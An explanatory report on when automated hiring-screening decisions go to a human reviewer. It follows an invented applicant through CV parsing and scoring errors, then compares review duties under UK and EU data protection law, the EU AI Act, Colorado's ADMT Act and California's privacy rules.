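# Sending automated hiring decisions to a person: review triggers, overrides and pass marks

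## How a screening tool reaches a decision and where a person can step in

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, sorts or rejects job applicants. Some tools apply fixed rules, such as turning away anyone without a driving licence. Others use a statistical model trained on past applications, or a language model that grades a CV against the job description. Employers buy them largely to cope with volume. In the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026) from the CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources, 58% of employers reported more applications from unsuitable people over the past year and 33% reported more from suitable ones.

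Software that can reject thousands of applicants in an afternoon will make some mistakes. An employer that uses it has to choose which decisions go to a person and what that person may do about them, although the law settles part of this in some places.

### From the application form to the rejection email

Brackwater, an invented company, receives 5,000 applications in one recruitment campaign for customer-service staff. Its tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and advances applicants who score at least 60, the pass mark. Of the applicants, 1,500 could do the job, but Brackwater doesn't know that number, just as a real employer wouldn't know its own. One of the 1,500 is Ruth, who worked in a call centre for four years and was then off work for a year with a serious illness.

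Ruth's application passes through stages that real employers also use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and reported on those talks in *Recruitment rewired*. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the report describes practices but doesn't measure how common they are.

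Knock-out questions, which recruiters also call "kill questions" according to the ICO's *Key findings*, come first. The applicant answers yes or no to questions about, for example, the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, and the software passes or rejects the applicant. Because the rule is simple, mistakes come from what goes into it, such as a wrong click, a certificate due next month, or a "requirement" that the job does not need. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance that the regulator has been revising, also describes software that wrongly concludes that someone has no right to work, and software that excludes people who live far away even if they plan to move. A person can help most before the recruitment campaign opens, by reading the questions as an applicant would.

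Next the software extracts facts from her CV into fields for employer, job title, dates and qualifications. Ruth has laid out her CV in two columns, but the software reads straight across the page, so it attaches the wrong dates to the call-centre job and turns four years into one. Nothing in the resulting table suggests a mistake, and every later stage relies on it. It is hard to say how often this happens. The *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) from Resume Genius, a CV-building company, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers, and 21% said that formatting or extraction problems made CVs harder to review. Only 13% thought that layouts with images or heavy design worked with their system. A person will catch this kind of error in seconds if they compare the fields with the original CV, but not if they see only the fields.

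Many tools then give each applicant what recruiters call a fit score. The recruiter chooses features that suit the role, such as adaptability, and gives them weights, and the software calculates the score from the applicant's answers or CV. Ruth loses points for her apparently short experience, and more for the year out. The ICO's draft guidance lists that second error too, describing software that eliminates people for a CV gap caused by serious illness. It also describes a call centre whose software learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and then rejected similarly qualified women. In the Resume Genius survey, a third of hiring managers said that their software puts too much weight on keywords.

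Some tools rank applicants as well as scoring them. This affects where a person should look, because an applicant's rank depends on who else applied. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of a tool that rejects everyone below a minimum pass mark and ranks the rest. Hiring managers interview the people at the top and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. An applicant can therefore clear the pass mark and still be rejected because of their rank, without anyone considering their application.

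Many employers add an automated test or interview, such as a behaviour game, a personality questionnaire, a written exchange with a chatbot or a recorded interview that software transcribes and scores. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. The result is again a score, which can be wrong because the connection dropped or the transcript was garbled, or can accurately measure a trait that has little to do with the work. Ruth does well on Brackwater's test, and the tool combines the result with her CV score to give her 57.

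The last stage is the rejection message, which in the ICO's worked case is a pre-scripted email. It closes the application even if the score is wrong. Ruth learns that she was unsuccessful but nothing about the missing three years, so she has no particular reason to complain, and by the time she did, Brackwater might have filled the posts. The ICO's draft guidance expects employers to correct such errors fast enough that the applicant does not drop out of the process unfairly. The easiest way to do that is to put a hold on the rejection, which keeps it from going out or taking effect until review ends. Correcting an error before the email goes out takes someone a few minutes, while correcting it afterwards may require an apology and a second round of interviews.

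### How many employers reject automatically

Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary widely, partly because the surveys asked different people different questions. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed its panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. These figures are approximate because SHRM did not weight the answers and its report gives two different sample sizes, 1,908 and 1,722. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers in June 2026 and found that 58% said they used AI to screen CVs, up from 35% a year earlier. Resume Genius treats that comparison as showing only the direction of change, because some of the survey's wording changed. In the UK, the CIPD calls adoption of many recruitment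 technologies "fairly limited". The trend towards more use is clearer than the current level. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a 2025 Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

It is less clear how common automatic rejection is. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. The ICO's source for that wording is a trade article, The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*. In Zinc's own account, *10 recruiting stats you need to help improve your candidate journey*, Kampen (2025) wrote only that 37% use AI "to reject candidates",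 which would also cover a recruiter who asks the software for a recommendation and then rejects the candidate personally.

American surveys spread even further:

- Resume Genius found that 37% of its 1,000 hiring managers let applicant tracking software (the database that stores and sorts applications) screen people out on criteria that the managers had set. Only 6% said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review.
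- MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) is a survey of 1,000 US human resources staff by another CV-building company, and 65% of them said that AI rejects applicants before a person sees them.
- Resume.org surveyed nearly 1,400 US workers in August 2025. As HR Dive reported, only 26% of the companies that used AI required human oversight of every rejection.
- Enhancv, also a CV-building company, interviewed 25 US recruiters. All of them used knock-out questions, according to HR Gazette, but only two had set their systems to reject people on the content of the CV. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* presents the same result as a rebuttal of the popular belief.

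Much of the difference between these numbers probably arises because some managers count knock-out questions as automatic rejection and others think only of scores. Employers can also be mistaken about their own practice. Most of those who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported a human decision, but the regulator concluded from the evidence that many of the decisions were fully automated. None of the surveys checked what the systems had done. It seems safe to say that rejection by preset rule is routine, and that a substantial minority of employers reject people on a score that nobody has questioned. A more exact figure would require the systems' logs.

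### Two kinds of error, one of them hard to see

A false rejection means rejecting an applicant who could do the job, as happened to Ruth, and a false advance means advancing one who could not. Suppose for simplicity that all 5,000 of Brackwater's applicants get past the knock-out questions. False rejections then come from the 1,500 who could do the job, and false advances from the 3,500 who could not. If the tool rejects one in ten of the able applicants, 150 people are in Ruth's position.

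An employer cannot tell from a vendor's accuracy figure how many suitable people the tool rejects. A tool that rejected all 5,000 of Brackwater's applicants would be right about 3,500 of them, so it would be 70% accurate but useless. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of a tool that is 99.9% accurate and screens 20,000 applications, and says it is likely to eliminate 20 suitable people. But 20 is the total number of errors, and they are all false rejections only if the tool never accepts an unsuitable person. To find out, an employer would have to ask the vendor for the false rejection and false acceptance rates separately.

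Employers easily discover false advances, because some of those applicants do badly at interview and others struggle in the job. In Resume Genius's June survey, 45% of hiring managers said that in the past year they had regretted choosing someone who looked good on paper and then underperformed. Employers get no such evidence of false rejections. Ruth goes to work for somebody else, and Brackwater never has an appraisal, a sales figure or a manager's opinion to compare with her score of 57. It can check its scores against job performance only for the people it hired. Its evidence is therefore skewed towards making the tool stricter, because it sees the bad hires but not the rejected applicants who would have done well.

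Some employers suspect that AI is making them miss good applicants. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% said that AI may have filtered out applicants they would have advanced. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports a survey by the job site CV-Library in which 35% of recruiters said AI tools had made them miss strong applicants. These are impressions, because most respondents had no way of seeing whom they had missed. The ICO's draft guidance relies on applicants to spot mistakes. Employers would tell them what the software screens for, so that those who meet the criteria can challenge a rejection. This helps when the software checks a clear minimum requirement, but much less when it gives a fit score, because Ruth cannot know that she deserved more than 57.

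### Four responses, and what should set them off

A person who steps in can do four things. The smallest is to review one case by reading the application alongside the tool's output and forming a view. The reviewer may agree with the tool. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output, such as giving Ruth an interview despite her score. The ICO's draft guidance tells employers to record every override, as evidence about both the tool and the reviewers, who can bring in biases of their own.

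An override corrects Ruth's case but doesn't change the tool, which will misread the next two-column CV in the same way. To help the people already affected, Brackwater needs to reopen past decisions, finding every rejection that rests on misread dates and deciding those applications again. It also needs to stop the tool until someone has found and fixed the fault, or the tool will keep wrongly rejecting new applicants.

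An escalation trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that sends a screening decision to a person. Some triggers concern one applicant, such as a score just under the pass mark, an empty field where the CV clearly has an entry, or a fact the applicant disputes. These lead to a review and perhaps an override. Others concern the whole system, such as a jump in the rejection rate from one week to the next, a widening gap between men and women, or a new version of the software from the vendor. None of these can be seen in a single application, so somebody has to watch the totals and have the authority to stop the tool in the middle of a campaign. One kind of trigger can set off the other. For instance, Brackwater might decide that three overrides with the same cause count as a system fault and require it to search for everyone else affected.

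The ICO's case study of a recruiting manager suggests why it helps to write down beforehand which cases need a closer look, rather than leave that to a recruiter's judgement on the day. Her software marked applicants red, amber or green and gave her their full answers, and she had been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrated on the greens, read some of the ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, which means approving the tool's output without considering the case. At three minutes each, Brackwater's 5,000 applications would take 250 hours to read, so a recruiter short of time will naturally start with the people most likely to get the job. But false rejections are among the low scores, which get the least attention when she decides on the day what to read.

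Recruiters working separately can also see too few cases to notice a problem. If ten of them share Brackwater's campaign, each may see only a few oddly short work histories. Two recruiters with different habits will treat the same application differently, whereas the ICO expects employers who rely on human involvement to apply it to every applicant at a given stage. An employer can also count the cases a written trigger catches and change the trigger if it catches too many or too few.

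No list of triggers will cover every case, so a recruiter should be free to review a case that fits none of them, but not to skip one that a trigger has caught. Writing good triggers doesn't replace reviewing the applicants themselves. The ICO makes the same point about the managers and psychologists who help configure a scoring model: they do their work long before anyone applies, so it cannot change the outcome for a particular person.

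## When the law requires a person to look

Employers write most escalation triggers themselves, but in some places the law adds its own. These laws differ in what triggers the duty, what counts as a real review and when the duty starts. None of them requires a person to read every application before the employer rejects anyone, although the EU's data protection law comes close. More often, the employer may let software decide but must then give the applicant a notice, an explanation or a review by a person. Employers can often avoid some or all of those duties by having a person make the decision, so each law needs a way to distinguish a person who makes the decision from one who only approves the software's.

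Suppose Brackwater runs the same campaign in the UK, Germany, Colorado and California, and in each place its software automatically rejects Ruth because she scored 57.

### The UK: review everyone, or let applicants challenge the result

The UK's rules changed in February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, took effect. The old Article 22 banned significant decisions made by software alone, with a few exceptions. The new articles allow them if the employer provides safeguards. The ICO described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

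The safeguards apply when software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The ICO's recruitment report treats rejection by a screening tool as significant enough. Under Article 22A, software makes a decision alone if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ruth's rejection meets both conditions. Article 22C therefore requires Brackwater to tell her about the decision, let her give her side, let her contest the result and have a person intervene if she asks. Nobody has to look at her application until she asks, and she is unlikely to do so unless Brackwater has told her that software made the decision and that she can challenge it.

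The ICO expects meaningful human involvement to come from a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its draft guidance adds that this person should be trained to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. If someone reviews Ruth's file a week after the rejection email, that may satisfy Article 22C, but it cannot make the original rejection a human decision.

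A process can easily fail this test. The recruiting manager rejected each of her red applicants herself, but the ICO classed those rejections as solely automated because she had only glanced at the applicants. The green applicants, whom she considered properly, got a human decision. The red applicants needed the safeguards, but they were the ones her employer was least likely to think of. The ICO also describes a recruiter whose tool ranks applicants on their interview answers. This recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each applicant. That process passes the test, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply to it.

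Employers can therefore review every applicant properly, or accept that software is deciding and provide the safeguards. Reviewing everyone would take Brackwater the 250 hours estimated earlier, or more if borderline cases need longer than three minutes. If instead 200 rejected applicants asked for a person to look, and each review took 20 minutes, that would take about 67 hours. Safeguards take less time in this example, but they help only the people who ask. An employer can also combine the two by reviewing some applicants and offering safeguards to all the others. It cannot review only the high scorers and offer the low scorers no safeguards.

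Ruth's illness complicates the choice. Health information is special category data, which the law protects more strictly, and Article 22B largely bans software from making significant decisions alone based on it. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the draft guidance, an employer can let software do this only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and either a contractual need or a legal authority. If Ruth wrote on her CV that she had been ill and the software used that fact, Brackwater probably had no right to reject her without involving a person. The position is less clear if the software only counted the months between jobs, because a gap is not itself health information even when illness caused it. A cautious employer would have a person review any application that mentions illness.

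The draft guidance leaves out systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. An employer might argue that a knock-out question, such as one that rejects everyone without a driving licence, is similar and so does not make an automated decision. Some lawyers might advise against relying on that comparison, because a card's type is rarely in doubt while an applicant can easily click the wrong box. Losing a chance of a job also matters more than having to find another card. Offering the safeguards to people who fail a knock-out question takes little effort and avoids the argument.

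The ICO published the draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. An employer relying on its wording should check whether a final version has replaced it. The articles apply whether or not the guidance is final. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

### The European Union: a ban with exceptions, and later a duty of oversight

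Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision that software makes alone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can use such a process only if it is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because applicants may not feel free to refuse.

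The remaining ground is necessity. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that automated decisions might be necessary for a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable people without first using software to sift out irrelevant ones. Brackwater's case is weaker because one recruiter could read 5,000 applications in about six weeks, which is expensive but possible. Even an employer that can rely on necessity has to let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

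In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click to approve what the software recommends. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

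It isn't certain how far this judgment applies to hiring. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas an employer that runs a vendor's tool on its own applicants is usually responsible for both the score and the rejection. But the court looked at what normally happened after a low score, and the same question can be asked about job applicants. If a recruiter only glances at the applicants the software marks red and rejects nearly all of them, the employer will struggle to show that the recruiter made the decisions. UK courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

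The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, regulates the tool more than the individual rejection. It classes AI that filters job applications or evaluates applicants as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system.

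Neither article requires a person to review each application, so an employer could comply with both without anyone looking at Ruth's, as long as somebody competent was watching the system and could step in. The AI Act therefore mostly supports system-wide triggers, such as a jump in the rejection rate, while the GDPR governs whether software may reject Ruth on its own. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people like her a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That could help her decide whether a challenge under the GDPR was worth making.

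Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 of the AI Act is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then either.

### Colorado: a score that the recruiter saw

Colorado's new law on automated decisions can apply to an employer even when a person makes the final hiring decision. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and the duties start on 1 January 2027. The act replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which includes software whose scores, rankings or recommendations help someone decide about a person, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*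 (2026). The duties apply when ADMT "materially influences" an important decision, including hiring.

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that an automated tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner concludes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the law has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. The firm adds that most evaluative hiring tools would be covered, since an employer would have little reason to buy a score that it didn't use.

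The Colorado Department of Law, which the state's Attorney General heads, adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, after changing them a good deal during drafting. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department proposed a first version in August and, after more than sixty comments, issued an interim draft in October that added a framework for deciding when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Much of the published commentary describes those drafts, so an employer should check the date of any summary.

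Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if an employer reviewed a rank, score, classification or recommendation before or during a decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review of the candidates. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

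The employer can show that the person who made the decision independently reviewed substantial information apart from the tool's output, had a reasonable amount of time, had the authority to conduct their own review and knew the subject. Evidence that the employer has made a decision that went against the tool also counts.

The employer of the manager with the coloured scores might rebut the presumption for the green applicants, whose answers she read, but it has nothing to rebut it with for the red ones. Colorado and the UK would therefore probably reach the same result in her case, although the UK regulator's test is whether software decided alone and Colorado's is whether the score made a difference. The results can differ when a manager is careful. The UK rules on automated decisions stop applying once a recruiter has properly considered an applicant, while a Colorado employer has to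 be able to prove that the consideration took place and that the score did not influence it.

Time may be the hardest item to prove. An employer that buys software to get through applications faster will have logs of how fast its recruiters worked. If they show that someone rejected 3,000 people in an afternoon, training certificates and a written policy won't help much.

Hiding the scores from recruiters doesn't solve the problem if the software still decides which applications they see. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists uses that can count as material influence, including filtering, organising or narrowing the information that a decision maker considers. But the statute excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for a person. Software that only copied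 Ruth's CV into a table might therefore be excluded, yet its mistake about her dates would mislead a recruiter as badly as a low score would. Brackwater's software also scores her, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

### What a Colorado employer owes after a rejection

An employer that cannot rebut the presumption must give applicants clear notice that it uses the tool. After a rejection, it has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the tool's role. According to Staney, the adopted rules also set deadlines of 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. The applicant can also ask to have wrong personal data corrected.

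According to the business magazine ColoradoBiz, the statute says the reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant available evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. The adopted rules add that AI may not assist in the review. That would help Ruth, because a reviewer who reads her CV itself instead of the software's table will see the four years at the call centre.

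The August draft also required an independent reviewer. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, the reviewer should "whenever feasible" be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and should know the subject well enough to match the seriousness of the outcome. The department revised its text after August, so employers will need the adopted version for the exact wording on independence.

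The timing is less helpful to Ruth. If Brackwater uses all 30 days to tell her about the tool, and she asks for a review that same day, the answer can arrive 75 days after the rejection, when Brackwater may already have filled the posts. Putting rejections on hold would avoid that, but these deadlines don't require it.

Employers can also refuse a review, because section 6-1-1705 grants one only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Duane Morris, *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions*, 2026). The legislature did not define that phrase, but the adopted rules list factors to consider, including the potential harm to the applicant, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff (National Law Review, 2026). An employer that refuses on these grounds has to support its decision with specific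 evidence.

Under the staffing factor, an employer that bought screening software because it had too few recruiters could cite the same shortage as its reason for not reviewing anyone. Whether this succeeds will depend largely on how strictly the Attorney General reads "specific evidence". The cost argument looks weak for an employer like Brackwater, since it would have to review only the people who ask. At the rate assumed earlier, 200 requests would take one recruiter less than two weeks. The argument would be stronger for a small charity with one part-time administrator, and Colorado's act, unlike California's rules, has no size threshold and covers nonprofits.

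### The objections of business and privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a federation that represents American businesses, has argued that Colorado regulates too many decisions. Its July comments, written before the department had drafted any rules, asked for an assurance that the act does not cover a person who exercises independent judgment, even if that person frequently agrees with the tool (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber wanted the test to be whether the person has the practical ability and authority to override the output, not whether they routinely do so. Its response to the August draft, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, added that a match between the output and the decision does not prove that the output caused the decision.

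The Chamber has a point that a reviewer who agrees with a tool about 19 times in 20 isn't necessarily careless, since a careful reviewer would do the same if the tool were right about 19 applicants in 20. But the Chamber's alternative test is too easy to pass. The manager in the ICO's case would have passed it even while rejecting people after a glance, because she had the answers in front of her and the power to advance anyone she liked. The adopted rules treat a past disagreement with the tool as one piece of evidence among several. That seems a better compromise, although it gives employers a reason to collect a few overrides as evidence.

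The Chamber's remaining objections concern cost and time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the Chamber that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but Crenshaw objected that this statement doesn't define those violations or bind anyone later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged dates. Weeks are a short time in which to build a review process, although the statute had been public since May. A notice-and-cure period eases the problem, because until 1 January 2030 the Attorney General must give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible.

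Privacy and consumer groups pushed in the opposite direction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly answered the department's early questions about the phrase "materially influence". In October they called for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing. The department could strengthen the rules only so far, because two of the features that most weaken an applicant's position are in the statute. The act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue, and it includes the words "commercially reasonable".

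### The lawsuit that delays enforcement in Colorado

The AI company xAI is challenging Colorado's ADMT Act in federal court, in *xAI v. Weiser*. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to file a motion asking the court to block the act. A court order bars the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, from enforcing the act until 14 days after the judge rules on that motion. xAI may decide not to file one.

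After adoption, the Attorney General still had to issue an opinion on the rules and file them with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so the state would have to publish them by 12 December for them to be final on 1 January.

The act still takes effect on 1 January. Because only the Attorney General can enforce it, the court order means that an employer that isn't ready by then will probably face no immediate penalty. It is less clear whether the Attorney General could later pursue violations from the weeks when the order applied. An employer that waits for the judge's ruling would also have to set up notices, records and reviewers in a hurry if xAI lost.

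### California: a right to opt out, with an exception for hiring

California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decisions as part of its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). Colorado's duties begin the same day.

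Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules cover only companies that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

They also cover fewer tools, because the software must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. *Reminder* (2026), by the US law firm Taft, quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must examine it together with whatever else bears on the decision, and must have the power to settle or alter the outcome in light of what they find. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the software has not replaced human decision-making and the duties don't apply. The manager who glances at red applicants would fail the second requirement. A recruiter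 who considers each application would pass, without having to overcome a presumption like Colorado's.

The rules cover Ruth's automatic rejection if Brackwater is large enough. Brackwater must tell her about the tool before using it and, if she asks, explain the tool's logic and how it used the output. It must also either let her opt out and have her application decided by another process, or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Of these legal rights, only the opt-out can keep Ruth away from the software altogether. Opting out has a drawback for her, however, if she suspects that the other process is slower or that recruiters will wonder why she chose it.

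Under an exception for hiring, an employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It is doubtful that an employer can rely on this exception if the score includes things like Ruth's year out of work, which is weak evidence of how well she answers the phone. It is also hard to show that a tool works, because employers can compare scores with job performance only for the people they hired. If Brackwater did meet the conditions, Ruth would get a notice and an explanation, but no right to have a person look at her application.

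Another Californian measure, SB 947, concerns discipline and dismissal. It does not cover hiring, so it gives a rejected applicant nothing.

### Triggers by regime

| Regime | What sets off the duty | What a person must then do | What counts as real review | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the applicant asks | A competent person with authority and discretion considers the case; to avoid the duty, this must happen before the decision takes effect | In force since February 2026 |
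| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by software alone, which can include a score that the employer relies on heavily | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene on request | A person decides without drawing strongly on the score | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk recruitment system | Oversee the system and be able to disregard its output or stop it; no review of each case | Oversight by people with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
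| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A rejection that the tool materially influenced; the state presumes influence if the employer reviewed the score | Reconsider on request within 45 days, as far as commercially reasonable | A trained reviewer with authority considers the evidence, without help from AI and without defaulting to the output | 1 January 2027; a court order restricts enforcement |
| California privacy regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making at a covered business | Hear an appeal, unless the employer offers an opt-out or meets the hiring exception | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | 1 January 2027 |

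## Disputed, missing or unverifiable information

Most of the legal rights described so far apply only after a rejection, and only if the applicant asks. An employer can act sooner by setting its own triggers for human review when there is a problem with the information a tool uses. It needs one trigger for applicants who dispute a fact and another for information the software cannot verify.

### When an applicant says that a fact is wrong

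Ruth could complain to Brackwater that she worked at the call centre for four years, not one, or that she deserved more than 57. Brackwater should give either complaint to a person. A document can show who is right about the dates, so that person should check the record and run the score again. Her score is a judgement about how well her past prepares her for the job, which no document can settle, so for that complaint they should read her application and form their own view.

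Some entries that look like facts are guesses made by software. Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, describes software that builds profiles of applicants with traits such as teamwork or introversion. A database may list "introverted" next to a date of birth. To tell a guess from a fact, a recruiter can ask what evidence would prove the entry wrong. If a payslip, a certificate or the CV itself could do so, the complaint is about a fact.

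An applicant who points out something the tool has wrong should trigger a review, whether by form, by reply to the rejection email or by phone. Applicants shouldn't have to use words like "dispute". The recruiter puts the rejection on hold or, if it has already gone out, reopens the application and tells the applicant so. She then compares the original application with the fields the software extracted, and asks the applicant for a document only if that doesn't settle the matter. She needs the authority to change the record and run the score again. The case closes when the applicant knows what the employer corrected and then decided, and someone has recorded whether the same error could affect other people.

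Most applicants will never send such a message, because they can't see the fields. Brackwater could show them the extracted work history before they submit and ask them to confirm it. Ruth would have noticed "call centre, 1 year" immediately. Some people will click "confirm" without reading, so this would reduce errors but not replace the trigger.

### Colorado's correction right and the pause "where possible"

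Colorado's act separates facts from judgements in much the same way. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to correct personal data that is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that the right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) describes the same limit for employers. Ruth could therefore have her dates corrected, but she would have to request a human review to challenge her score of 57.

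Under the October draft of the state's rules, Ruth could at least find out her score, because the draft counted a final score as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, and wanted employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. An applicant could learn little about the model from her own score, though a rival might learn more from a few thousand scores shared online. Ruth needs the extracted work history more than the score, and a category such as "employment history" would not show her the missing three years.

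The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes the correction procedure in the most detail. The employer would correct the data in its existing systems and report back within 45 days. It could ask for documents if it needed them, but would have to explain why and could use them only to check the data. If the data came from someone other than the applicant and the employer had no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough. An employer that refused would have to give its grounds, such as a documented belief that the request was fraudulent, and explain how to appeal.

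Ruth supplied her own CV, so the rule about taking her word would not help her. She hardly needs it, because the CV Brackwater already holds shows the right dates.

Correcting a database entry does not undo a rejection, but under the August draft an applicant could also ask for reconsideration. The employer then had to redo the decision with the correct data and send her the result. The response to a complaint about the tool depended on what had gone wrong. As Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains, a transcription error or other malfunction might lead the reviewer to correct the tool and run the process again. If the tool had considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably look at further evidence from the applicant. Ruth's dates fall under the first approach and her year of illness under the second.

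The rules become harder to follow when a vendor or data broker holds the data. According to Crenshaw, the October draft gave the employer 15 days to list every third party that held relevant data and explain how to exercise rights with each. The Chamber wanted employers to have 45 days and to name only the direct supplier. That would be easier for employers, but an applicant might have to trace an error back through several companies.

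Under both drafts, the employer would pause the rejection "where possible" while it corrected the data. The pause was still in the October version, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department kept the correction right when it adopted the rules in November, but employers should check whether the adopted text still includes the pause.

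A pause won't help if Brackwater has filled every post before Ruth hears about the tool. If it doesn't hold rejections, it can at least keep some interview places free until applicants have had time to object.

### The UK right to contest

If software alone made a hiring decision, applicants in the UK can contest all of it under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, including the judgement behind it. Ruth could use one message to dispute her dates, the score and the weight the tool gave to her year out.

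Ruth also has a right under Article 16 to have inaccurate personal data corrected, even when a person made the decision. If a recruiter considered her case carefully but worked from the incorrect extracted table, Article 22C would not cover the rejection, though she could still have the table corrected. While Brackwater checks the disputed data, she can ask it under Article 18 to stop using them. That doesn't suspend the rejection, but Brackwater would find it hard to defend a decision that rests on data it is not currently allowed to use.

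### Disputes before rejection under US credit law

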